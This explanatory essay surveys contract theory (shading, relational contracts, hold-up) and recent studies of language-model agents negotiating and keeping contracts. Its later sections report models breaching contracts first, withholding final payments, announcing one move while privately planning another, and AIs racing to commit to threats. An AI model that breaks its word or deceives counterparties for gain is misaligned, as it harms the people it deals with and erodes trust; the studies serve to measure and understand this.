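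They also draw some narrower lessons from economics. A school that pays teachers by test results encourages them to teach to the test, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. A designer who can measure a self-driving car's speed but not its courtesy may likewise want to reward speed less. Another lesson is to give the system a stake in the wider result, much as a principal might sell the firm to its agent. For example, a program that labels photographs could lose reward when its labels bring the company bad publicity. Finally, a powerful system's original reward function affects how hard it will resist a designer's later attempt to replace it, just as an old contract sets the terms for bargaining over a new one.

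Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central claim is a conjecture that they did not test on any system. Language models trained on human writing have since learned much about what people condemn, so the vase is probably no longer a hard case. Cases where an agent gains from its own reading of a norm are harder. The worker's employer can dispute her view of what was reasonable, and a judge can overrule it, but a self-executing program pays out before anyone can object.

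### Law as training material

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposed using law to supply the missing terms. Lawyers often rely on standards, such as a trustee's duty to act in the beneficiary's interest, which people can apply to situations nobody listed. Court opinions show how judges have applied these standards, so developers could use the opinions as training data and ask legal experts to check the results.

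Nay prefers law to the ethical views of developers or to surveys because elected bodies have endorsed it and courts settle what it means. He admits it reflects past political power and is an imperfect record of what people value. His proposal is to teach AI systems to understand what humans want from them, which he distinguishes from enforcing the law against AI. He also cites Cullen O'Keefe's related idea of a "law-following AI", which would comply rigorously with a defined set of human rules and interpret them using lawyers' methods.

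A standard on its own may not be enough. In their later article, Schwartz and Scott observe that contracts contain standards only alongside concrete terms that show a court what the parties were trying to achieve. An AI agent probably also needs to know the purpose of a standard. A household could tell its shopping agent to be reasonable about shops that raise a price after quoting it, and the agent might still boycott every shop in town for adding the bottle deposit required by law. If the household also explained that it wanted to deter shops from luring customers with false quotes, the agent could see that charging the deposit is not that kind of conduct.

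Someone would still have to settle the doubtful cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether robots will need their own courts or similar institutions to do this.

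## Is it better to fix the terms or to leave them open?

Courts and customs deal with gaps after something has gone wrong, but the parties decide at the drafting stage how many gaps to leave. They can settle the price and the details in advance, or set only limits and decide the rest when they know more. In the standard theory, parties who can bargain freely lose nothing by waiting unless one of them has to invest first. Hart came to doubt this after concluding that people aren't fully rational when they write contracts.

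Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. If the terms allow several outcomes, each side tends to feel entitled to the one it likes best, so at least one will be disappointed. A party who feels cheated then does only what a court could force it to do. Hart and Moore call this shading. An aggrieved wedding caterer still serves the food but skimps on the cake, or refuses to talk through a last-minute worry. Customers can shade too, by paying late or giving a bad reference.

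In the model, a party loses nothing by shading. A party who feels short-changed by an amount a shades enough to reduce the other side's payoff by θa, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy is worth 100 to the company and costs the studio 40 to make, and the two don't agree on a price until just before Christmas, when neither can find another partner. The company feels entitled to pay 40 and the studio feels entitled to receive 100. If they settle on 70, each feels cheated of 30. With θ at one half, each shades enough to cost the other 15, so each ends up with 15 instead of 30. A higher price would reduce the studio's grievance by as much as it increased the company's, so the pair would still lose 30 in total. An agreement not to shade wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it.

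Fixing the price in January avoids this loss, even though nobody in the example has invested anything. Hart and Moore think a January price causes no resentment because the company could still choose among many studios then, and the studio among many customers. Neither blames the other for a price that the market set. By December, each has had time to persuade itself that it contributed most to the toy.

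### A price or a range of prices?

A fixed price can block a good trade. In this variation on an example by Hart, a cloth shortage would raise the studio's cost from 40 to 70. Both sides will know the cost, but neither can prove it to a court, and either can walk away without penalty. Studios compete for the work, so the company can offer a fixed price of 40, or it can offer a range from 40 to 70 and choose the price later.

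| | Price fixed at 40 | Company picks from 40 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain if cloth is plentiful | 60 | 45 |
| Company's gain if cloth is scarce | 0 (no trade) | 30 |
| Average gain, 10% chance of a shortage | 54 | 43.5 |
| Average gain, 30% chance | 42 | 40.5 |
| Average gain, 50% chance | 30 | 37.5 |

Under the price range, the company pays 40 when cloth is plentiful. The studio knows the company could have paid 70, feels cheated of 30 and shades by 15. Paying more wouldn't help the company, because each extra 1 it pays reduces the shading by only 0.5. When cloth is scarce, the studio gets 70, the most the contract allows, and has no complaint. The company therefore prefers the fixed price as long as the chance of a shortage is below one in three.

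If the studio had money, the company could have both advantages. With a 10 percent chance of a shortage, they could fix the price at 70 and the studio could pay 27 at signing. They would then always trade, with nothing to argue about, and the company would gain 57, the whole average gain from trade.

Some price ranges cause no grievance. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a good is worth 9 and costs nothing to make in one situation, and is worth 20 and costs 10 in another. No single price suits both, but a range from 9 to 10 does. In the first situation, the buyer would walk away from any price above 9, so the seller can't expect more. In the second, the seller would refuse any price below 10, so the buyer can't expect to pay less.

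A message game wouldn't solve the problem in the other cases. People in this model compare what they get with every outcome the procedure could have produced, including those that never occur, so a more elaborate procedure that adds possible outcomes gives them more to resent.

Fixing a price early has its own risk if market prices change later. Hart and Moore compare a wedding in six months with one in five years. Catering prices will hardly change in six months, so it makes sense to agree on a price now. Over five years they may change a lot, and whichever side did worse than the market would feel cheated by the old price, so the couple and the caterer might do better to wait before signing a contract.

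### Fixing the wage but not the task

The same reasoning can explain why an employer usually sets the wage in advance but decides later what the employee will do. Hart and Moore imagine a host who hires a musician for an evening without knowing whether Bach or Shostakovich will suit the guests.

Suppose the music that suits the guests is worth 20 more to the host than the alternative, but is always more tiring to play, which costs the musician 4. If the host chooses on the night, the musician feels cheated of 4 and shades by 2. If the contract specifies Bach, nobody feels cheated, but Bach is the wrong choice half the time. Each wrong choice loses the pair 16 (20 minus 4), so the average loss is 8, and the host should choose on the night. If the better music cost the musician 12 instead of 4, shading would cost 6 and specifying Bach would lose only 4 on average, so the contract should name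 the composer.

In general, with Δ as the difference to the host and δ as the difference to the musician, the host should choose if

Δ > (1 + 2θ)δ

If the musician cares much more than the host, she should choose, which makes her more like an independent contractor. Either way they should fix the fee, because changing it only moves money from one to the other. Coase and Simon took the fixed wage for granted in their accounts of employment.

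### Testing the theory in Zurich

Hart and Moore admitted that no single experiment supported their assumptions. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), whose article shares the main title *Contracts as Reference Points* with theirs, ran an experiment with 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, they grouped two buyers with two sellers, and they reshuffled the groups between rounds so that nobody could rely on a reputation.

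The good was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. The seller's production cost was 20 with 80 percent probability and 80 otherwise. Delivering low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a seller had to pay to hurt the buyer. Anyone who didn't trade received 10.

Each buyer first chose a type of contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction that started at 35. For a rigid contract, the auction set the price, which was always too low for trade when costs were high. For a flexible contract, the auction set the bottom of a price range that went up to 140, and the buyer picked the price after the buyer and the winning seller had seen the cost. If the cost was high, the buyer had to pay at least 95.

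If people cared only about money, sellers would never deliver low quality and buyers would pay the minimum. Buyers would then earn an average of 93 with the flexible contract and 86 with the rigid one, so they would always choose the flexible one.

| | Rigid, low cost | Flexible, low cost | Flexible, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 | 98.4 |
| Sellers who delivered normal quality | 94% | 75% | 70% |
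| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 | 29.7 |

Across both kinds of situation, buyers earned 77.9 with rigid contracts and 68.9 with flexible ones. They chose the rigid contract 38 percent of the time in the first round and 56 percent in the last.

Simple resentment of a small share does not easily explain the sellers' behaviour. Sellers earned less under rigid contracts, yet they seldom retaliated. Under flexible contracts, when the cost was low, buyers had to pay at least 75 to get normal quality as often as they did for about 40 under rigid contracts. Every seller worked under both types of contract, so this comparison is between the same people. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never delivered low quality and 24 delivered it only under flexible contracts. The behaviour of ten clearly contradicted the theory.

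Two variations support Hart and Moore's explanation. When the experimenters lowered the top of the range from 140 to 95, sellers shaded less. When they replaced the auction with a random draw from the same distribution of prices, sellers often shaded under rigid contracts too. Sellers seem to accept a low price if competition set it.

Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that whether rigid contracts pay better depends on the numbers used in the experiment. If high costs were more common, the flexible contract could easily pay better. The experiment also ruled out upfront payments and always let the buyer set the price, so it tests how people react to contracts and doesn't identify the best one.

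### What talking and renegotiating change

Buyers in that experiment couldn't explain themselves, but a company could tell the studio in January that it will pay 40 unless cloth is scarce and 70 if it is. The studio might then accept 40 without resentment. Hart and Moore expected this to work when the price depends on something as easy to observe as rain at a wedding. They were less hopeful when it depends on costs and values, because the studio can persuade itself that its special skill deserves the higher price.

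A follow-up paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011), studied such informal agreements. According to Hart, flexible contracts did better when the buyer could send a message explaining how he would set the price, but the trade-off with rigid contracts remained. In a somewhat different experiment by Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness, people could talk freely, and flexible contracts did better than rigid ones. So the size of the loss from leaving terms open depends on how well people can explain what they mean to do.

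The follow-up also let buyers offer a new price when costs turned out to be high. Hart reports that sellers didn't expect a new price when costs were low, and didn't shade when they didn't get one. Some shaded after a renegotiation in the high-cost case, but the trade went ahead. Hart and Moore had worried that if the company raised the price from 40 to 70 in a shortage, the studio might conclude that the price is always open and resent getting 40 in a normal year. They thought the coherent position was to put any flexibility in the original contract. On the follow-up's evidence, a fixed price that the parties reopen only in an emergency works better than the theory suggested.

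### What changes cost on a building site

Highway contracts offer evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis studied paving jobs that California had put out to tender. Once work starts, crews often find that the plans don't fit the ground, and the state and the contractor have to agree on changes and how much to pay for them. Contractors expect this and raise their bids.

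Bajari and his co-authors estimated from those bids that the cost of adapting the contract made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. That cost was much larger than the contractors' profit margins in the same estimates.

This cost includes interrupted work as well as arguments over money, so we can't tell from it how much comes from people feeling cheated. But it counts against the assumption in Grossman and Hart's model that renegotiation is free. It doesn't follow that the state should fix everything more tightly. Bajari and Tadelis argued in 2001 that a fixed price encourages a builder to save money but makes later changes harder, so it suits a simple job better than one whose plans are likely to change.

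### Writing loyalty into the contract

David Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Hart propose a middle way in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*. The parties write guiding principles into the contract and use them to settle whatever the terms leave open. These principles include loyalty, which roughly means giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own, and equity, which means sharing gains and burdens fairly.

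In the cloth example, the company and the studio could keep the range from 40 to 70 and add that the price should follow the studio's cost. If the price was then 40, a studio that had agreed to this might feel cheated of only 10 rather than 30. It would then shade by 5, and the company would prefer the range whenever the chance of a shortage was above one in seven, rather than one in three as before. These numbers are invented, but the experiments with messages suggest that this effect is possible.

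The word "fair" has the weakness that Hart and Moore saw in informal promises, because the studio can still decide that its design work deserves 60. A principle probably helps most if the two discuss examples when they sign, while each still has other partners to choose from.

### Promises between people who will meet again

Stewart Macaulay showed in 1963 that business people often do without explicit contracts, although they know the risks (cited in Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner 2008, *Williamson Meets Hart*). One reason he found is that both sides want to keep doing business. Economists use the term "relational contract" for an informal promise that people keep for the sake of future dealings.

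Suppose the company promises the studio a bonus of 20 for careful paintwork, which no court could judge. Once it has the toys, the company could save 20 by breaking the promise, but the studio would never trust it again. Each further year of trust is worth V = 8 to the company, and after each year there is a chance q that the two will deal again. The company keeps its promise if

20 ≤ V × q / (1 − q)

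If q is 80 percent, the right-hand side is 32, and the company pays. If q is 60 percent, it is 12, and the company doesn't. If both sides know which deal will be the last, the company won't pay the final bonus, so the studio won't earn it. The company then has nothing to lose by withholding the bonus before that, and the whole arrangement can unravel.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy combined this idea with ownership in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). Ownership affects how tempting it is to break a promise. If the studio owns the finished toys until the company collects them, a company that withholds the bonus might have to pay an extra 12 to get them. It would save only 8, so it would keep its promise even at 60 percent. But the studio would now be tempted to sell the toys to someone else who offers more.

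### Agents that take no offence

None of these works is about AI agents, so the rest is inference. Hart and Moore's trade-off depends on resentment. If the studio used a software agent that never shaded, the company could offer the range from 40 to 70 and pay the cost each time. With a 10 percent chance of a shortage, it would gain 57 on average. The range would beat the fixed price whenever a shortage was possible.

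Leaving terms open may do no harm if one side takes no offence. Hart and Moore acknowledge that if buyers never shade (hold back effort because they feel shortchanged), the trade-off in their model disappears, because the seller can set the price and has no cause for complaint. The buyer can get its share through a payment in advance. So a company whose agent doesn't mind a high price could let an easily offended human studio set it. But the people an agent acts for or deals with may still mind. If a dental practice's agent promises a patient "an afternoon appointment", the patient can feel cheated by one at half past five, even if the agent feels nothing.

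Hart and Moore also describe shading as shorthand for other costs, such as haggling, that don't depend on anyone's feelings. Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner show how a purely selfish seller can make having a contract worse than having none. In a version with invented numbers, a studio can make a standard toy, worth 100, for 60. It can also spend 20 on a new design that is worth the same but costs only 30 to make. The contract sets a price of 80 and lets the studio deliver either toy, so the studio should gain 30 from the new design after paying for it, compared with 20 from the standard toy.

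But for 5, the studio can design a worthless toy that costs 10 to make and that a court can't tell from the improved one. It threatens to deliver this toy and collect a profit of 70. To get the standard toy instead, the company has to leave the studio just as well off.

| | Studio's gain | Company's gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, studio invents the better design | 30 | 20 | 50 |
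| Contract, studio uses the loophole | 65 | −30 | 35 |
| No contract, company has all the bargaining power | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Any reward large enough to pay for the real design would also pay for the sham, which is cheaper. Casas-Arce and Kittsteiner conclude that the parties should leave the contract incomplete in their simple example, where the seller can create only one new product. An agent that can search a long contract for loopholes with almost no effort would make the problem of shams worse, even if it were good-natured.

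Relational contracts need no feelings either, since the company in the bonus example only compares 20 with what it expects to gain in the future. But they need partners who can recognise each other and remember what happened, so they would work badly between agents that trade under pseudonyms. Guiding principles may work on people by changing what they resent, but two selfish agents would respect a principle only if they expected to deal again or if someone could enforce it.

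## Do AI agents write adequate contracts, and do they keep them?

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that AI has two opposing effects on how complete contracts are. A language model can draft pages of terms in seconds, so if contracts have gaps because clauses cost money to write, AI should close some of them. But lawyers who use AI can also fight lawsuits more cheaply, and if disputes cost less, the parties have less reason to agree on everything in advance.

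Thompson's example is a buyer who wants a contract for a used van. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract has 100 possible gaps, ranked by importance. Filling gap number n costs n in lawyers' time and saves 100 − n in expected legal costs later. The buyer fills gaps until filling the next one would cost more than it saves.

| | Gaps filled |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 |
| Drafting costs half as much | 66 |
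| Disputes cost half as much | 33 |
| Both cost half as much | 50 |

Thompson therefore calls the overall effect ambiguous. He offers no data, and to make predictions he assumes that the two effects are about equally strong. Large construction projects should then get more complete contracts, because any delay is so expensive that the last clause is worth nearly as much as the first. Contracts for mass-produced goods should become less complete. Their clauses all cost about the same to write, so when disputes get cheaper, many clauses at once stop being worth writing. He also expects AI to do little to reduce the cost of finding out what happened or of enforcing the terms, so facts that nobody can prove would still cause gaps in contracts.

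Thompson writes about lawyers and their clients. Extended to an AI agent that writes its own contract and pays almost nothing for drafting, his model predicts that the agent will fill nearly every gap worth filling.

### A contract as a limit on plans

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called ContractSim to test how two language models negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English and how models carry out such contracts. In the main setting, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The contract runs for eleven weeks, alternating between weeks when the customer pays and weeks when the caterer buys ingredients and delivers. Six versions differ in how much depends on luck, how much the customer values the food and how much money the caterer starts with.

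To score a contract, Sajja and colleagues treat it as a constraint on joint policies. A policy is a plan for what to do after anything that might happen, and a joint policy is a pair of plans, one for each side. The contract ω rules out the pairs that are too likely to break its terms, which leaves

Π(ω) = {π : the probability that π satisfies ω is at least 95 percent}

Suppose the caterer has an empty fridge and has promised three soups this week, each needing one tomato. In the most uncertain versions, an order of six tomatoes brings three to six, and an order of five brings two to five. A caterer who orders five will be short one time in four, so the contract rules out that order even though it doesn't mention tomatoes.

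A contract can be incomplete in this framework because it leaves several plans open, or because events can make its terms impossible to satisfy.

The benchmark is a player called the rational conditional complier. It maximizes its earnings within the contract as long as it sees the other side comply, and it stops paying or delivering once the other side breaks the terms. Sajja and colleagues value each contract by what the two sides would earn if both played this way.

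### What the agents agreed

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each version. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations. When luck played no part, some of their contracts were as good as any that Sajja and colleagues could compute.

Under high uncertainty they did much worse. In one version, only three of the nine pairings reached deals that on average left both sides better off than no deal. The costs in that version may explain why. A tomato costs $2.50 on average, but about a quarter of each order goes missing, so the tomato in a soup effectively costs about $3.33. The customer values the soup at $3, so it loses money, though a caterer who ignores the missing deliveries will think it makes a profit. The customer insists on at least one of each dish per delivery, so the caterer has to cover the loss on soup with the profit on pizza, which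 costs about $8 in ingredients and is worth $12.

Across all six versions, 15.1 percent of deals weren't mutually beneficial, and 77.4 percent met the 95 percent reliability standard. The models also often passed over a better offer before accepting a worse one.

A much simpler program did better than the models. It opens with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and makes small random changes to the other side's last offer. It found deals that benefited both sides even under high uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues plotted its best results over many settings against the models' averages over three negotiations.

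None of the models' contracts contained a contingency clause. The models could have agreed that a shortfall would reduce the next payment, that the caterer could make it up the following week, or that two pastas could replace a missing pizza. Sajja and colleagues calculated that such clauses could have raised the payoffs without making the contract less reliable. The models had up to 50 rounds to propose them at no cost. So drafting costs can't have stopped them, and cheaper drafting alone wouldn't have the effect the forecast assumes.

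When Sajja and colleagues instructed the models to include contingency clauses, the models did so, but their contracts became hardly any more complete or reliable. The models could write the clauses but failed to identify which ones would help.

### Who broke the contract

To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games in which one side or both followed a fixed program. Against a conditional complier, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. As the caterer, Gemini broke it first in 16.1 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9 percent and Claude in 41.7 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for the benchmark caterer.

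GPT-5.6 Sol produced the upper figure when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food, and ended up about $22 better off than the benchmark customer. The final bonus for careful paintwork creates the same temptation. In one game, Claude played the caterer and stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

The gaps in the contracts don't explain these breaches. In the uncertain versions, Sajja and colleagues varied the chance that a diligent caterer could satisfy the contract from 55 to 95 percent, and the models breached about as often at every level. Adding contingency clauses didn't help either. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, assisted by another language model, classed 93.6 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent for caterers, whose supplies can fail.

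Sajja and colleagues told the models to put their own payoff first. The game had no court, no refunds and no future dealings, so a customer who followed the instruction had no reason to make the last payment. Sajja and colleagues reply that it can be rational to commit to a contract and carry it through, because otherwise nobody will sign with you. But their models never faced that consequence, because they were given a ready-made contract and a partner who trusted them.

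The breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to breach first or described institutional incentives such as future dealings. Customers' earnings then dropped towards the benchmark and caterers ended up well below it, so much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking promises.

The models retaliated in at least 89.5 percent of games in which the other side broke the contract first, but Claude, playing a caterer, lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped delivering.

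The experiment tested only one game. Sajja and colleagues also ran versions about hotel cleaning and AI hosting, but these differed only in the names and the larger sums. The two sides couldn't talk or renegotiate after signing. A human caterer whose tomatoes had spoiled would probably call the customer and offer something else. If the agents could have done the same, they might have settled some of the breaches that weren't deliberate.

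### Promises without a contract

Other researchers have tested looser promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six standard games, each played once. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models write their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five.

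In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two models cross a small board of coloured squares. Each step costs a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts without one of the colours. The players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing makes them keep their promises.

| | Who chose the promise | Other players | Promises broken |
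|---|---|---|---|
| Catering contracts | Researchers | A program that complied as long as the model did | 16 to 90% of contracts |
| Games played once | Researchers | None, only a list of their announcements | 56.6% of scenarios |
| Games played ten times | The model | Four copies of the model | 0 to 98.6% of announcements, by game and model |
| Crossing the board | The model | A copy of the model | 1 to 94% of promised payments, by model |

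These rates measure different things, and a high rate isn't always harmful. In one of the games, a player who volunteers gets 0, and a player who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if nobody does. A model that has announced it will volunteer, and sees that two others have announced the same, can drop out and gain 1 at nobody's expense, provided the others keep their word. If all three players reason this way, nobody volunteers and they all lose 5. The promise to volunteer is also an incomplete commitment, since it leaves open what happens if others volunteer too. In the one-shot games, models broke their promises in 72.9 percent of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4 percent of the cases where their gain would harm the group.

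In one of the repeated games, diners split a bill, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They broke 98.4 percent of their announcements and earned 2.99 each on average. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2.00.

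The two studies seem to conflict on whether models know they are breaking their word. In the one-shot games, most models usually didn't acknowledge in their explanations that they were breaking a promise. In the repeated games where models broke the most promises, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. The difference may come from the questions. In the repeated games, the researchers asked each model to write down both what it would announce and what it would do, which encourages two different answers. In the one-shot games, they asked only for a move and a brief reason.

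Some models kept their announcements more often when the game was repeated. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. But in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent to more than 30. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as idle talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

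The figures for crossing the board include promises that players couldn't keep because they had run out of chips. *Empty Commitments* (2026) concerns a related failure, in which an agent makes a promise that it already has no way to keep. For example, a dental practice's agent might promise to remind a patient on Friday although it has no memory between conversations and can't send messages. Honesty wouldn't help this patient, and a penalty would help only if it led the practice to check what its agent can do.

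### When something enforces the terms

Wyse and colleagues also let their players negotiate a contract before the game started. In one version, a program stored the agreed terms and moved the chips automatically, and a player who didn't have the chips they owed scored zero. In another, the contract was the conversation in which the players had agreed on terms. A separate language model reread that conversation at every move and decided whether the contract covered the move.

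On the boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the coded contract, and 46 percent with the natural-language contract.

Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, though each player needed help with two. The contracts were therefore usually incomplete, and the players had to make further deals during the game. They proposed an average of 3.0 such deals per game under the coded contract but only 1.4 under the natural-language one. Players who turned down a deal cited their contract as the reason 94 percent of the time with the natural-language contract and 74 percent with the coded one. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete, which left them worse off than if they had had no contract.

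On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Under ownership theory, we would expect the player with the better outside option to get more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed the chance to get more and defaulted to even splits.

These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each played only against itself, and most played each board once. Wyse and colleagues add that coded contracts may work less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome, which wasn't tested in their game.

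### An option that the buyer can reopen

Even a well-drafted contract may protect nobody if one side can profit by reopening it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated Hoppe and Schmitz's hold-up experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in place of people (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*).

A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. Under an option contract, the buyer may later buy it for 15. The buyer will do so only if the seller has adapted it, so the seller adapts it and earns 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer almost nothing, and the seller, having already spent the 8, will do best to accept.

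| | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no new offers | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, new offers allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

Unlike people, the agents behaved exactly as the theory of cooperative investments predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute the human result to the contract's role as a reference point. If they are right, the sense of entitlement that makes people resent flexible contracts also makes a renegotiable contract worth signing. Agents without that sense of entitlement would not resent flexible contracts, but a renegotiable contract would not protect them either. When Yao and colleagues told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the product, none offered more than 1 on the scale it was shown, for a product worth at least 22.

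The models' training data may include textbook discussions of hold-up, so Yao and colleagues changed the numbers to check whether the models were reproducing a memorized answer. In half of the changed cases, the option price was so low that the buyer would buy the product even if it wasn't adapted. Investing would have wasted money in these cases, and none of the 48 sellers invested.

Yao and colleagues told the agents in their hold-up experiment to maximise profit, but removing that instruction changed no investment decision under the option contracts or without a contract. In ContractSim, Sajja and colleagues reduced breaches by adding a rule against breaching or a reason to expect future dealings. These results don't contradict each other, because Yao and colleagues only removed a goal. They left the payoffs in view and didn't ask the buyer to treat the seller fairly.

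Smaller models were less consistent. In a separate test, the agent was the investor and could name its own price to a program that would accept almost any offer. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol made the best possible choice every time. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of 88.9 out of a possible 137, mostly by offering far more than necessary. A firm with a weaker agent could therefore lose money even under terms that favour it.

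Yao and colleagues recommend an option contract that rules out renegotiation, if the parties can commit to one. The human figures come from a different laboratory, where people played for real euros. The agents met only once and had no reputation to protect. The recommendation also rests on games in which each agent knew from the start what the product could be worth and what it would cost. After a surprise like the dye ban, the clause that protected the investment would also prevent the parties from changing the contract.

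## Should an AI agent revise a commitment when it discovers a possibility it had missed?

When the dye ban made their contract absurd, the company and the studio could talk to each other. An agent whose commitment is a policy fixed inside it, like the shopping agent with its boycott, has no partner to talk to. If it discovers something it had never thought of, it has to decide alone whether to keep the policy.

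A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why an updateless agent has reason to stick to its policy. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski 2024) starts from a version of it. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains the agent nothing. An ordinary agent therefore keeps its money, which means Omega would have paid it nothing on heads. An updateless agent pays, because it judges its policy by the probabilities it had before the toss.

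The same habit makes an agent's threats and promises believable, since others know that it won't reconsider when the time comes.

### The race to commit first

If binding oneself is an advantage, it is better to do so before anyone else does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve.

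Both drivers would make better commitments if they thought longer, but each loses if the other commits in the meantime. Who commits first depends on what each agent knows when it decides, not on clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about, so it can lose the race simply by working out what its rival has done.

If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies long before they meet, then turn out to disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have to share 100 units of computing power, of which the first can use at most 60. John Nash's theory of fair bargaining picks the split with the largest product of gains, which is 50 each. Another theory, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That fraction is five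 eighths here, so the first gets 37.5 of a possible 60 and the second gets 62.5 of a possible 100.

If each AI has committed to fight anyone who offers it less than its preferred theory would give it, their demands add up to 112.5 when only 100 is available, so they fight. Either might have chosen a softer commitment if it had known the other theory existed.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might be more prone to this than people. They can alter their own code, so drastic commitments are easier for them to make and for others to believe, and they may care less about their reputations. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one. Years earlier he had resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he couldn't bind himself.

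*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for superintelligent systems, but within days its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, narrower claim was that the solution might prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap only a little, as with the 12.5 units here.

### Alice and the reckless driver

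Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. They worry that the race to commit first will push early advanced AIs to make commitments while they are still unaware of many possibilities.

A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan when it discovers a possibility it had missed. An open-minded agent works out which probabilities it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that would have been best under those probabilities. It needs a longer list of possibilities and new starting probabilities, which an agent that has only seen a coin land tails does not.

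Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Alice faces an opponent who moves first but can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that daring would cause a crash and therefore swerves, but if her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he dares. So she commits to daring and expects to get 0.

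But she may also meet, with probability p, a reckless opponent who dares whatever her policy is. If she always dares, she loses 10 with probability p, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the opponent dares, her payoff is −1, because both kinds of opponent dare against that policy. She should therefore swerve if p is more than one tenth.

| Probability of a reckless opponent | Always dare | Swerve if the opponent dares |
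|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 30% | −3 | −1 |

Now suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be reckless. She commits to daring, and then her opponent dares, which she had thought impossible. She now realizes that he might be reckless. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway and crashes.

After seeing her opponent dare, an open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought reckless opponents were before the game. She swerves if the answer is 30 percent but dares if it is 5 percent. In the second case, a normal opponent would have swerved against her policy of daring, so she can be sure that this one is reckless and that she will crash. An ordinary agent would swerve in both cases, because swerving gives −1 and crashing gives −10. Open-minded agents are therefore still updateless, and discovering a possibility doesn't always release them from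 a commitment that will hurt them.

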